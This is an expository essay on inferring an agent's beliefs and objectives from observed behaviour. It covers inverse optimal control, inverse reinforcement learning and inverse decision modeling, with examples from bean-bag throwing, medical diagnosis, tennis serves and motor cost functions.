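# Inferring what an agent was optimising: a way to connect normative and descriptive models of decision-making

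## Normative models, descriptive models and the proposal to infer the objective

Inverse inference means estimating the goals and beliefs that would make an agent's observed behaviour the best choice. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience, economics, control engineering and artificial intelligence all do some version of it. They take the mathematics of optimal choice, which was developed to work out what a rational agent should do, and use it in reverse to infer goals from behaviour. Normative models of the best decision and descriptive models of what people actually do are usually kept separate, and some of these researchers hold that inverse inference connects them.

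In an experiment by Chéla Willey and Zili Liu, participants threw bean bags at targets 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 feet away. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the throws in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*. One participant whose data they show tended to overshoot the near targets and undershoot the far ones.

One response is to compare the throws with those of an ideal observer. This is a model whose beliefs match the true statistics of the task and whose objective is the one the experimenter set, which here is to hit the target. It has the same blurry view of the distance and the same unsteady arm as the participant, so it sometimes misses too, but it does as well as anyone could with those limits. If the participant's throws differ from the ideal observer's, the researcher calls the difference an error.

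Another response is to fit a curve to the throws without considering what the best throw would be. A straight line relating target distance to landing distance, with a slope below one, would describe this participant's tendency with two numbers. It would probably predict the next throw at a 6-foot target quite well, but it would not explain why the slope is below one.

Inverse inference starts from the throws and looks for beliefs and costs that would make them the best ones available. Suppose that the participant cannot judge distance exactly, and expects targets to lie somewhere around 7 feet. A target that looks 3 feet away is then probably a little farther off than it looks, and one that looks 11 feet away is probably a little nearer. Someone with those beliefs should throw long at near targets and short at far ones. (When Straub and colleagues fitted models of this kind, the expected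 distance they inferred for this participant was close to the true average of the targets.)

### What makes a model normative or descriptive

A normative model specifies the best decision given a stated objective and stated beliefs. Calling a decision "best" does not endorse the objective. For example, one can write a normative model for a safe-cracker who wants to open the safe before the guard returns. Whether anyone may use such a model to criticise a person's choices is a separate, disputed question.

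*Inverse Normative Modeling of Continuous Perception and Action* (Straub, 2025) gives two reasons why cognitive scientists like normative models. Such models explain behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, as people do in everyday life. Knowing the optimal solution to a task also narrows the hypotheses about the mental process that produces the behaviour.

A descriptive model summarises or predicts actual choices without implying that they are optimal for anything. The straight line through the bean-bag throws is one. In research on interception, in which people walk towards a moving target, the dominant models are more elaborate. They are online control strategies, which account for the walker's path without assuming a goal or an internal model (the walker's own beliefs about how the world works and how the senses report it). Straub compared one such strategy with a model that computes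 the optimal path and found that both captured people's average trajectories equally well, although the strategy performed much worse once the simulation included realistic noise and delays. Researchers therefore cannot determine from a good fit to the average path whether the walker has an internal model.

A model's equations alone do not determine whether it is normative or descriptive. Expected utility theory, for example, has served as both. It represents a person as choosing the gamble whose possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability, have the highest total utility, where utility is the value of a payoff to that person. Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that the economist Jacob Marschak defended the theory in 1951 as an account of how rational people should choose. In the same year, two experimenters published a test of it as a prediction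 of how students and soldiers do choose. They used the same equations as Marschak to make a different kind of claim. Inverse inference is possible for the same reason, since a researcher can keep a normative model's equations and fit them to data as one would fit a descriptive model.

### The parts of a Bayesian decision

Most of the work on perception and movement uses Bayesian decision theory, which breaks a decision into parts. In the bean-bag task, the state of the world, $s$, is the true distance of the target. The thrower has only a noisy impression of it, $m$. Before looking, the thrower considers some distances more likely than others, and these probabilities are the prior belief, $p(s)$. The thrower also has some sense of how reliable the impression is, expressed as the probability $p(m \mid s)$ of getting the impression $m$ when the true distance is $s$. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying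 these two probabilities and rescaling so that the results add up to one across all distances gives the updated belief, $p(s \mid m)$.

A belief does not yet settle where to aim. That takes a cost function, $\ell(a, s)$, which states how bad it is to take action $a$ when the state is $s$. The best action, $a^*$, is the one with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \int \ell(a, s)\, p(s \mid m)\, ds$$

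The chosen aim is the one with the smallest average cost. Each aim's cost is averaged over every distance the target might have, with more weight given to the distances that now seem more probable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior belief is a bell curve centred on 7 feet, the visual impression is exactly as reliable as the prior, and the penalty for a miss is the square of its distance. The updated belief is then centred halfway between the impression and 7 feet, and the squared penalty makes that centre the best aim. The best throw is therefore 5 feet for a target that looks 3 feet away, and 9 feet for one that looks 11 feet away. Sharper eyesight weakens this shift towards the middle. If the spread of the visual noise is half that of the prior, the impression gets four times the prior's weight and the best aims become 3.8 and 10.2 feet. The bean-bag data show the same tendency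 towards the middle, though it is smaller than in these examples.

Changing the cost also changes the best aim, even if the beliefs stay the same. Straub and colleagues consider throwers who also mind the effort, so the cost combines the squared miss with the squared length of the throw. If the miss gets nine tenths of the weight and the effort one tenth, the best aim is nine tenths of the believed distance. In the first example, the 5-foot throw shrinks to 4.5 feet and the 9-foot throw to 8.1. The thrower knows that these throws will probably fall short of where the target seems to be, but prefers them because they take less effort.

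A bag does not always land where the thrower aims it, so the fuller version of the formula averages over possible landing points as well as possible distances. In the model that Straub and colleagues use, landing points scatter more on longer throws, as they do in real human movement. This makes long throws riskier than short ones, so under a squared cost the best aim moves a little shorter.

### Inferring the assumptions

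To use this machinery, a researcher has to specify the prior belief and the cost, and commonly takes both from the experiment. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, describe this practice in research on movement. The researcher hypothesises a cost function for the task, computes the optimal way to move, simulates it, and compares the simulated movements with the recorded ones. The closer the match, the more nearly optimal the researcher takes people to be.

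A poor match has at least two explanations. The person may have chosen badly, or may have chosen well by other standards. Straub's thesis states that a Bayesian model yields a true optimum only if its beliefs match the actual statistics of the world and its cost function matches the rewards of the actual task. People can fail to meet that condition and still act rationally, since their beliefs may differ from the statistics of the experiment and their costs from the task the researcher assigned. In a throwing task, for example, participants bring a lifetime of experience throwing at other distances, and their costs include fatigue and mental effort, which the instructions don't mention. Straub and colleagues add that priors and costs can vary between participants, in which case no single setting chosen in advance will be right for everyone.

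Straub concludes that researchers who want to explain behaviour by beliefs and goals cannot assume these beforehand and "must infer them from behavior". The thrower and the researcher therefore face different inference problems. The thrower has to infer the distance $s$ from the impression $m$. The researcher placed the target, so knows $s$, and can measure where the bag landed, but never sees $m$. The researcher wants to infer a set of numbers describing the thrower: how blurry the impression is, where the prior belief is centred and how wide it is, how much the throws scatter, and how much effort matters. For any candidate set, the Bayesian model gives the best aim, and from that the probability of the recorded landing points. The researcher then gives more credence to the candidates that make the recorded throws more probable.

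Straub and colleagues make a larger claim for this procedure, that inverse methods "conceptually reconcile normative and descriptive models of decision-making". They note that research on perception, movement and economic choice has commonly assumed optimality, and that critics have repeatedly objected that people are not always tuned to the statistics of the task and do not act only to fulfil the instructions. Inverse methods do not postulate that the behaviour was optimal but "infer under which assumptions the behavior would have been optimal". Schultheis and colleagues had already made much the same claim in 2021, for movements that unfold over time.

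The proposal is partly right. The fitted model is normative in form, because each action it predicts is the one with the lowest expected cost, but it is also used descriptively, since its parameters are estimated from what people did. It offers an explanation of the slope, which the straight line does not, and unlike the ideal observer it can accommodate a thrower who dislikes effort.

But the phrase "instead of postulating optimality" is slightly too strong. The researcher still postulates that the throws are optimal under some set of beliefs and costs that the model allows, and gives up only the narrower assumption that they are optimal for the task as the experimenter defined it. As a result, inverse inference cannot show that a participant fell short of the optimum for that task, as a comparison with an ideal observer can. If a participant ignored the instructions altogether, the researcher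 would simply infer unusual costs. The hypothesis of optimal choice fails only if every set of beliefs and costs in the model fits the data badly, which will seldom happen if the model allows enough of them.

### Where the idea came from

Economists faced a version of the problem first, because nobody can observe utility directly. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to calculate it from a person's choices between gambles, and Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, tried this on ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen. As Moscati describes the experiment, each subject could accept or refuse bets on a roll of poker dice, for real money, with 5 cents to lose and anything from 2.5 cents to about 5 dollars to win. The experimenters varied the prize until the subject accepted a bet about half the time, and took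 this as indifference. If losing 5 cents has a utility of −1 and refusing the bet a utility of 0, then indifference at odds of 2 to 1 against winning means that the prize has a utility of 2. Repeating this at seven different odds gave a utility curve for every subject but one, a student whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to be averse to risk and the guardsmen to seek it. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict the same people's choices over more complicated bets, and judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped", though generally in the right direction. The method assumed that people take the stated odds at face value, and experiments by the psychologist Ward Edwards soon suggested that they do not. If a bettor's private probabilities are also unknown, the equation has two unknowns and the choice no longer determines either of them.

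Engineers came to the inverse problem through the design of automatic controllers. They usually choose a performance criterion and compute the control law (the rule that turns the current state of a system into a correction) that does best by it. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked the reverse question, for which criteria a given control law is optimal. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, asked what criterion a person tracking a signal by hand would be optimising if their performance were optimal. In their simplest example, the operator applies a correction of $K$ times the current deviation, in a system whose deviations fade at rate $a$ when left alone. This behaviour is optimal for a cost that weights the squared deviation $K(K + 2a)$ times as heavily as the squared correction. With more complicated models of the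 operator the results were inconclusive, and some of the weights were negative, as if the operator wanted larger errors. Obermayer and Muckler also pointed out that a suitable choice of cost can make any control system optimal, even an unstable one, so the question means little until one restricts which costs are allowed. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the problem a generation later. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which each action affects the situation that follows. They suggested that a machine might acquire a skill by working out what an expert is trying to achieve, and that a scientist might find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They began by characterising the set of all reward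 functions for which a given policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) is optimal.

These lines of work developed in different fields and go by different names. Computer scientists say "inverse reinforcement learning" and speak of rewards, while control engineers and movement scientists say "inverse optimal control" and speak of costs, but a reward is a cost with the sign changed. Straub and colleagues use "inverse decision-making", though in the thesis Straub prefers "inverse normative modeling". Psychologists and neuroscientists have also used "cognitive tomography" and "doubly-Bayesian analysis", in which the researcher makes Bayesian inferences about a person who is making Bayesian inferences. Schultheis and colleagues consider work on Bayesian theory of mind closely related, because its models also allow the agent's beliefs to differ from the observer's. The methods differ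 considerably in what they take as known. Mosteller and Nogee took the bettors' beliefs as given and inferred only their utilities, whereas Straub and colleagues try to infer beliefs and costs from the same throws.

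## Deciding what to assume and what to infer

In the bean-bag model, the researcher infers a thrower's beliefs and costs, but assumes that the thrower picks the best aim given these. The researcher could not drop that assumption and infer from the throws alone both how people choose and what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that this is impossible even with a perfect record of what a person would do in every situation.

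One approach treats behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner. The reward function, $R$, represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner, $p$, is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, $\pi$, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and forgetfulness. The researcher knows the policy and wants to infer the planner and reward function behind it, but any pair for which $p(R) = \pi$ fits the behaviour perfectly.

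### Three commuters who walk to work

Suppose that a commuter can walk to work or take the bus, and always walks. Here are three accounts of why:

| Commuter | Reward for walking | Reward for the bus | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Contrarian | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Rule-follower | 0 | 0 | Walks, whatever the rewards are |

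The enthusiast likes walking and chooses well, the contrarian dislikes walking and reliably does the less pleasant thing, and the rule-follower wants nothing. All three make identical journeys, so a researcher cannot tell from a record of the journeys which account is true. Someone who wanted to help would still need to know, because offering a lift would be a kindness to the contrarian but a nuisance to the enthusiast.

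The same trick works for any policy, however complicated. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A planner that maximises this reward reproduces the behaviour, and so does a planner that minimises its negative. A planner that follows fixed rules ignores rewards, so it can reproduce the behaviour with any reward function. This is enough to prove Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

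This matters to anyone who plans to act on the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about agents with unreliable information on what to maximise. It means that whatever policy a helper follows, the person might have a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity and more data do not settle it

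Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is more surprising. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but this preference does not rule out the absurd accounts and leave the sensible one, even though the contrarian looks like a needlessly complicated theory.

They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Running the planner on the reward function generates the policy, so the program for any pair that fits the behaviour cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. All three absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be, because one can build each of them by adding a line or two to the policy's program, such as "ignore the rewards and do this". Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back also takes very little code. So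 whichever pair the researcher believes in, another pair that is about as simple fits the behaviour equally well and implies that the person wants exactly the opposite.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the correct answer is a single character. The result holds only for "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which the basic steps above are short, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts on each kind of decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.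 A full account of a person would need many such details. It would have to include which departures count as errors, on which cultures and individuals disagree, as well as what the person does. The conjecture seems likely to be true, but not much depends on it, because even if the sensible account were the simplest, its mirror image would be about equally simple.

More observations don't help either, unless the researcher already knows that the commuter chooses well. In that case, the researcher can infer from a bus ride on a rainy day that the commuter prefers a dry ride to a wet walk. Without that knowledge, the researcher can extend every account to fit each new observation. The enthusiast now gives the bus a higher reward than walking in the rain, the contrarian gives it a lower one, and the rule-follower's rule becomes "walk unless it rains". A perfect maximiser of $R$ and a perfect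 minimiser of $-R$ make the same choice in every possible environment, so no experiment on their choices could tell them apart.

Inference is still possible. People infer one another's aims all the time and often agree about them, without seriously considering the contrarian explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that they cannot have learned these from observing behaviour alone. A researcher has to make similar assumptions, usually by specifying the planner. Even then, different reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, and a wrongly specified planner can lead to a wrong objective.

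### Clamping some parameters and inferring the rest

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) accept that researchers must assume something and ask how much. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent is optimal, or nearly so, and infers only a reward function. Jarrett and colleagues consider this assumption stronger than necessary. A model of a decision-maker has many parameters, including rewards, beliefs about how the world works and various biases, and the researcher can choose which to hold fixed.

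They divide the parameters into a normative group, $\theta_{\text{norm}}$, which the researcher clamps at chosen values, and a descriptive group, $\theta_{\text{desc}}$, which the researcher infers. A fitting procedure $G$ takes the observed behaviour $\phi$ and the clamped values, and returns estimates of the rest. The planner $F$ then turns the full set of parameters back into behaviour:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{desc}} = G(\phi, \theta_{\text{norm}}), \qquad \hat{\phi} = F(\theta_{\text{norm}}, \hat{\theta}_{\text{desc}})$$

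An analyst can either assume the reward or infer it. A hospital that knows what it wants its doctors to achieve can fix the reward to that standard, and infer how consistently the doctors pursue it or how their beliefs differ from neutral ones.

Jarrett and colleagues call $\hat{\phi}$ a projection of the behaviour, meaning the closest match among the behaviours that the model can express. A fitted straight line is a projection of scattered points in roughly the same sense. The match may still be close if the clamped values are wrong. For example, the invented bean-bag thrower from earlier expects targets around 7 feet and dislikes effort, and the thrower's best aims run from 4.5 to 8.1 feet. If a researcher clamps the weight on effort at zero and infers only where the prior belief is centred, the best fit by least squares is a thrower who expects targets around 5.6 feet, with aims running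 from 4.3 to 8.3 feet. These aims are never more than 0.2 feet out, but the researcher has attributed the effect of disliking effort to a mistaken belief about the targets.

Jarrett and colleagues might not object, because they present the clamped values as specifications rather than factual assumptions. They treat the inferred parameters as an "as-if" interpretation of the behaviour, which makes no claim about what happens in anyone's head. This thrower does aim more or less as if expecting targets at 5.6 feet. But a researcher who wants to know what the thrower really expects needs evidence that the clamped values are right.

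### Flexibility, optimism and adaptivity

To show what their framework can do, Jarrett and colleagues model an agent that maximises its expected reward minus three information costs:

$$\text{expected reward} - \alpha\, I_{\text{action}} - \beta\, I_{\text{model}} - \eta\, I_{\text{belief}}$$

Each $I$ measures how far, on average, the agent's probabilities depart from a default, and is zero when they match it. The three coefficients determine how heavily each kind of departure is penalised, and their reciprocals have everyday names.

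Flexibility, $1/\alpha$, is the agent's readiness to abandon its default habits for a better action. If $\tilde{\pi}(u)$ is the default probability of action $u$, and $Q(u)$ is the value of that action given the agent's current beliefs, then the best policy is

$$\pi(u) \propto \tilde{\pi}(u)\, e^{Q(u)/\alpha}$$

When all actions are equally likely by default, this is the softmax choice rule, under which better actions are exponentially more likely but worse ones still occur. If one of two actions is worth 1 unit more than the other, an agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ takes the better one 88% of the time, but an agent with $\alpha = 10$ takes it only 52% of the time.

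Optimism, $1/\beta$, is how far the agent's working model of the world leans towards worlds in which it does well. It is zero for a neutral agent and negative for a pessimistic one. Adaptivity, $1/\eta$, is how readily the agent updates its beliefs on new evidence. A highly adaptive agent incurs almost no penalty for changing its beliefs, whereas an agent with very low adaptivity is penalised for surprises.

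Jarrett and colleagues first tested the method on simulated doctors. Each patient was equally likely to be healthy or diseased, and each test was 70% accurate. A test reduced the doctor's reward by 1 unit, a correct diagnosis added 10 and a wrong one subtracted 36. For a doctor who knows these figures, two positive results raise the probability of disease to 84%, and a diagnosis at that point is worth 2.9 units on average. A third positive result raises the probability to 93% and the value to 6.6, so another test is worthwhile. Neutral, adaptive doctors in the simulation waited for three positive results.

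Two kinds of biased doctor tended to stop after two tests. Optimistic doctors overestimated how much they had learned from the tests, while unadaptive doctors read the evidence correctly but settled for less of it. Jarrett and colleagues first applied conventional inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes unbiased doctors and infers only the rewards, and it could not distinguish the two kinds. It inferred that a wrong diagnosis was 2.7 times as bad as a correct one was good for the optimistic doctors, and 2.6 times for the unadaptive ones, with uncertainties of about 0.3. The true figure was 3.6 for both. When they fixed the rewards at their true values and inferred the biases instead, they could tell the two kinds apart.

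This is a favourable test, since the simulated doctors really did have the clamped rewards and the kinds of bias that the model allows. Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, in which clinicians decided every six months whether to order a brain scan. They clamped the cost of a scan at 1 and the reward for reaching 90% certainty at 2.5. The inferred $\beta$ was 3.86 for patients overall, but 602 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. A larger $\beta$ means less optimism, so the clinicians seemed less optimistic about the groups at higher risk, which Jarrett and colleagues note is in line with medical knowledge. (The differences among the three groups are smaller than they look. In terms of $1/\beta$, all of them are below 0.002, which is practically neutral, compared with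 0.26 for patients overall.)

It is less clear that the difference reflects optimism. Clinicians might value certainty more when the patient is older. The clamped reward is the same for every patient, so the model could not have represented this preference and would have fitted it as some bias instead.

### Fixing beliefs at the truth

Most commonly, researchers assume that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, and infer the objective. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, use it to study decisions such as medical diagnosis, in which someone gathers evidence under time pressure. They treat as known how common each disease is, how reliable each test is, and how likely a complication is to cut the process short. They then use the tests a doctor orders and the final diagnosis to infer how much weight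 the doctor gives to accuracy, to deciding in time and to the cost of the tests. This would show, for instance, whether doctors care more about missing a lethal disease than about missing a milder one with similar symptoms, and by how much.

What we infer about an agent's goals can depend heavily on the clamped beliefs. Suppose a doctor is just barely willing to treat patients who have a 20% chance of having a disease. If the doctor knows the chance is 20%, the decision implies that the doctor considers failing to treat a sick patient four times as bad as treating a healthy one. If the doctor wrongly believes the chance is 50%, the same decision implies that the doctor considers the two errors equally bad.

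Telling people the probabilities is not enough to justify the assumption, since they may not take stated odds at face value, as Edwards's experiments suggested. Better evidence is that people can state the probabilities accurately when asked, or that their behaviour changes in the right way when the probabilities change. Long practice with quick feedback and high stakes also seems a good reason to expect accurate beliefs, but one study suggests that professional tennis players have inaccurate beliefs despite having all three.

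### Fixing the objective: where tennis players serve

It seems safe to assume that tennis players want to maximise their chance of winning the match. Klaassen and Magnus (2009), in *The efficiency of top agents*, argue that this is reasonable at Wimbledon because the players are highly trained and compete for large prizes. We can then hold the objective fixed and infer the players' beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods in economics and machine learning, also use tennis as an example of how a known reward helps to identify beliefs.

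Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied where top professionals aim their serves: to the receiver's left, to the receiver's right, or straight at the body. (Rust is an author of both works.) Game theory predicts that when both players are doing as well as they can, a server who mixes directions is equally likely to win with each. If serving left won more often, the server should serve left more, until the receiver caught on and the advantage disappeared. Mark Walker and John Wooders found equal chances of winning in a well-known 2001 study. Anderson and colleagues had more data. Their test was also more sensitive, because they looked at the chance of winning the whole service game (the run of at least four points in which one player serves) instead of a single point. Small advantages build up over a game, so raising a server's chance of winning each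 point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62%. They rejected equal chances for most of the elite pairings they examined.

Anderson and colleagues inferred beliefs in stages. They first used match records to estimate how often each player's serves land in, and how often the player then wins the rally, depending on the direction, the score and the preceding serves. This step required no assumption about what the server is trying to do. They then held the objective fixed and looked for the probabilities a server would have to believe for the observed mix of directions to be the best one. This fit uses the outcomes of the serves as well as their directions, so the believed probabilities depart from the measured ones only as far as needed to explain the choices.

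If the clamped objective is to win the game, the servers seem too pessimistic, as if they believe they will miss more serves and lose more rallies than they really do. Anderson and colleagues then calculated how often each server would win by choosing the best directions given the measured probabilities. They used dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of decisions by reasoning backwards from the end. The table gives some of their results for hard courts.

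| Server and receiver | Games actually won | Games won according to the inferred beliefs | Predicted wins with the best directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 80% | 94% |
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 64% | 88% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81% | 76% | 88% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 87% |

Anderson and colleagues also tried fixing the objective at something more short-sighted. The assumption that the server wants to win the current point fitted best in four of ten elite pairings. The assumption that the server wants to win on the current serve, ignoring the second attempt that follows a miss, fitted best in three, and the assumption that the server wants to win the game fitted best in only one (Djokovic serving to Nadal). In the other two pairings, a purely descriptive model fitted better than all three. But a server with accurate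 beliefs who thought only about the current point would win nearly as many games as one who planned the whole game. Anderson and colleagues therefore conclude that the players optimise well enough but have wrong beliefs about their own strengths and their opponents'.

The predicted gains are probably too large to achieve in practice. They depend on the receiver continuing to play the same way, but a real receiver would notice if Nadal began to serve predictably, and nobody has tried the recommended strategies on a court. The records also omit the speed and spin of each serve, and players may know things about their own fitness that the researchers do not. Anderson and colleagues reply to the last objection that their strategies use less information than the players have and still do better on average, so private information cannot explain why the players do worse. This seems right, but it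 doesn't show that the assumption about the players' objective is correct.

Other researchers have questioned that assumption. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, allows players to care about how they win a point as well as whether they win it, and finds that a large majority give some weight to how they win. A player might, for example, prefer winning outright with the serve to winning a long rally. Such a player might knowingly give up some chance of victory, and a researcher who assumed that the player only wanted to win would infer false beliefs to explain the choice. *Rules create unequal rewards* (2026) considers effort instead. Points won in a lost game are wasted, so a player who is far behind may do well to ease off and save energy for the next game. Easing off is a mistake if the goal is to win the current game, but it may be good play if the goal is to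 win the match. The study finds that top players are closer than others to the best possible trade-off.

Prizes and training are good evidence that players want to win, but weaker evidence that they want nothing else, or that they want to win this game in particular. Players' own reports can also mislead. In an experiment with college players, *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compared the targets that players said they aimed at with the centres of where their serves landed. The stated targets were systematically riskier than those centres, which were closer to optimal. A researcher who fixed the players' intentions at what they reported would have underestimated how well they made decisions.

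### Adding a cost of thinking

A researcher who doesn't want to attribute an agent's mistakes to its beliefs or to unusual tastes can assume that working out the best action takes effort, and include a penalty for that effort in the objective. The information costs in Jarrett and colleagues' model are a penalty of this kind. An agent that sometimes takes the worse action may then be doing the best it can overall, because finding the better one every time would take more effort than it is worth.

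Rawat and Rust point out that it is not obvious why anyone should care about such a cost. In some versions of inverse reinforcement learning the agent gets a bonus for the randomness of its own policy, but in ordinary life people do not value randomness for its own sake. Rawat and Rust cite an answer by the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay. Suppose someone has to choose among several options without knowing how good each one is, and can first pay for information, at a price that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. If this person buys the best amount of information, their choices follow the softmax rule or a close variant of it. The choices look random because the person has left some things unknown. This explanation covers a single choice. In a sequence of choices people keep learning, so a model would also have to track how their beliefs change, which makes it much more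 complicated.

However, people could follow the softmax rule without trying to save mental effort. Economists more often derive the same formula by assuming that people respond perfectly to small influences the researcher cannot see. The rule can also simply describe an error-prone planner. As with the commuters, different combinations of planner and objective produce the same policy, and which one we assume affects what we should do for the person. Correcting an error-prone person's mistakes would help them, but a person who is saving effort has already decided that greater accuracy is not worth the trouble.

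Researchers can test the formula itself by changing the stakes. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.5 and the difference in value between two actions doubles from 1 to 2, the better action should rise from 88% of choices to 98%. A person who was only following a habit would not respond to the stakes in this way. To show that $\alpha$ reflects the effort of thinking, a researcher would need to make the thinking easier while leaving the rewards alone, for example by presenting the same information more clearly or allowing more time, and see whether $\alpha$ falls. It would also help to measure effort separately, perhaps by asking what people would pay to avoid a difficult decision.

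Armstrong and Mindermann are sceptical about taking this approach much further. In principle, one could describe many human biases as the best use of a limited brain in the environments where people evolved. They consider this extremely difficult in practice, and say it would require human goals to roughly match evolutionary fitness, which they do not. There is also a risk of explaining too much, because a researcher who can choose any penalty for thinking has the same freedom that Obermayer and Muckler warned about in control systems.

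### Inferring beliefs and the objective together

Because any clamped value may be wrong, Straub and colleagues infer both the beliefs and the objective in their study of bean-bag throws, although they still clamp the planner. Other researchers have inferred parts of the planner too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that estimates people's preferences together with specific flaws, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. This is possible because the researchers list the flaws to consider in advance and don't include the contrarian.

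With more unknowns, more combinations of them will fit the same behaviour. A server who keeps choosing the less successful direction may have the wrong beliefs or may enjoy that kind of serve, and we may not be able to tell which from serve directions alone. One response is to work with every combination that fits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this for an agent's internal model, and examines which actions the agent might take in new conditions given every model it could have. This is more honest than picking one combination arbitrarily, but the set of possible actions may be too wide to be useful.

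The alternative is to find a change that affects beliefs but not the objective, or the reverse. Anderson and colleagues mention the growing business of selling statistical analysis to athletes, which they take as a sign that players' beliefs were not accurate to begin with. Such analysis could also be used as an experiment. If a server believes the measured probabilities and then changes the direction of their serves, the earlier choices probably came from a mistaken belief. If the server believes them but doesn't change, a preference for that kind of serve becomes the more likely explanation.

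## Inferring beliefs and costs from single decisions

An experimenter who controls the errors people make can work out how much people mind those errors. Most models of movement assumed that people minimise their squared error, largely because this keeps the mathematics manageable. In *The loss function of sensorimotor learning* (2004), Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert instead measured how much people minded their errors.

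### Measuring the cost of a miss

People reveal something about their costs when they choose between patterns of error. Wolpert and Landy (2012), in *Motor control is decision-making*, give the example of missing a target by 2 cm twice, or by 1 cm once and 3 cm once. A person whose cost is the squared error prefers the first pair, which has a total cost of 8 rather than 10. A person whose cost is the absolute error is indifferent, since both pairs total 4. A person whose cost is the square root of the error slightly prefers the second pair.

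Körding and Wolpert's participants made this kind of choice when they decided where to point. The experimenters added random errors to what the participants saw, with frequent small errors in one direction and occasional large ones in the other. As an invented example, suppose a dot appears 1 cm to the left of the hand's position four times in five, and 4 cm to the right one time in five. These errors average zero, so someone trying to minimise the average squared error should point straight at the target. Someone trying to minimise the average size of the error should point 1 cm to the right, which puts the dot exactly on target four times in five but 5 cm away one time in five.

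A family of cost functions lies between these two, with a penalty equal to the error raised to some power $n$. With $n = 1.67$, the best place to point is 0.44 cm to the right, and with $n = 1.5$ it is 0.71 cm. An experimenter can therefore infer the power from the observed shift. Körding and Wolpert varied how lopsided the errors were and looked for a single cost function that would make the observed shifts optimal in every case.

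They found that the cost rose roughly with the square of the error when errors were small, but less steeply when errors were large. A power function with an exponent of 1.67 and an inverted Gaussian with a width of 2.03 cm both described it well. The inverted Gaussian is an upside-down bell curve that rises roughly with the square of the error at first, then flattens out, so that very large misses are all about equally bad. A 3 cm error is 9 times as bad as a 1 cm error under a squared cost, 6.3 times as bad under the power function, and 5.8 times as bad under the inverted Gaussian.

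So squared error approximates people's costs fairly well for small errors, but it overstates how much they care about their worst misses. A researcher who assumed a squared cost would also predict no shift in the example above, and on seeing one might wrongly conclude that the participant had misjudged the errors.

Errors in Körding and Wolpert's experiment went up to about 3 cm, a range in which their two formulas are hard to tell apart. At 17 cm, the power function makes an error more than 110 times as bad as a 1 cm error, while the inverted Gaussian makes it less than 9 times as bad. Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks with Different Noise*, used the same technique with errors of that size. They asked 24 people to follow a moving line with a cursor controlled by electrical signals from the forearm muscles, which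 are much noisier than a pointing finger. The best-fitting power was 1.69, almost the same as in the earlier experiment, but the width of the inverted Gaussian rose from 2 cm to 17.3 cm, because the participants still cared about the difference between large errors and very large ones.

Sensinger and colleagues conclude that the power function is the better general description. This seems right, but a power function has the same shape at every scale, so it would also fit people who judged each error relative to the usual errors in that task. The exact power is less settled. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* describes a later experiment with lopsided errors, in which people minimised roughly the squared error when errors were small.

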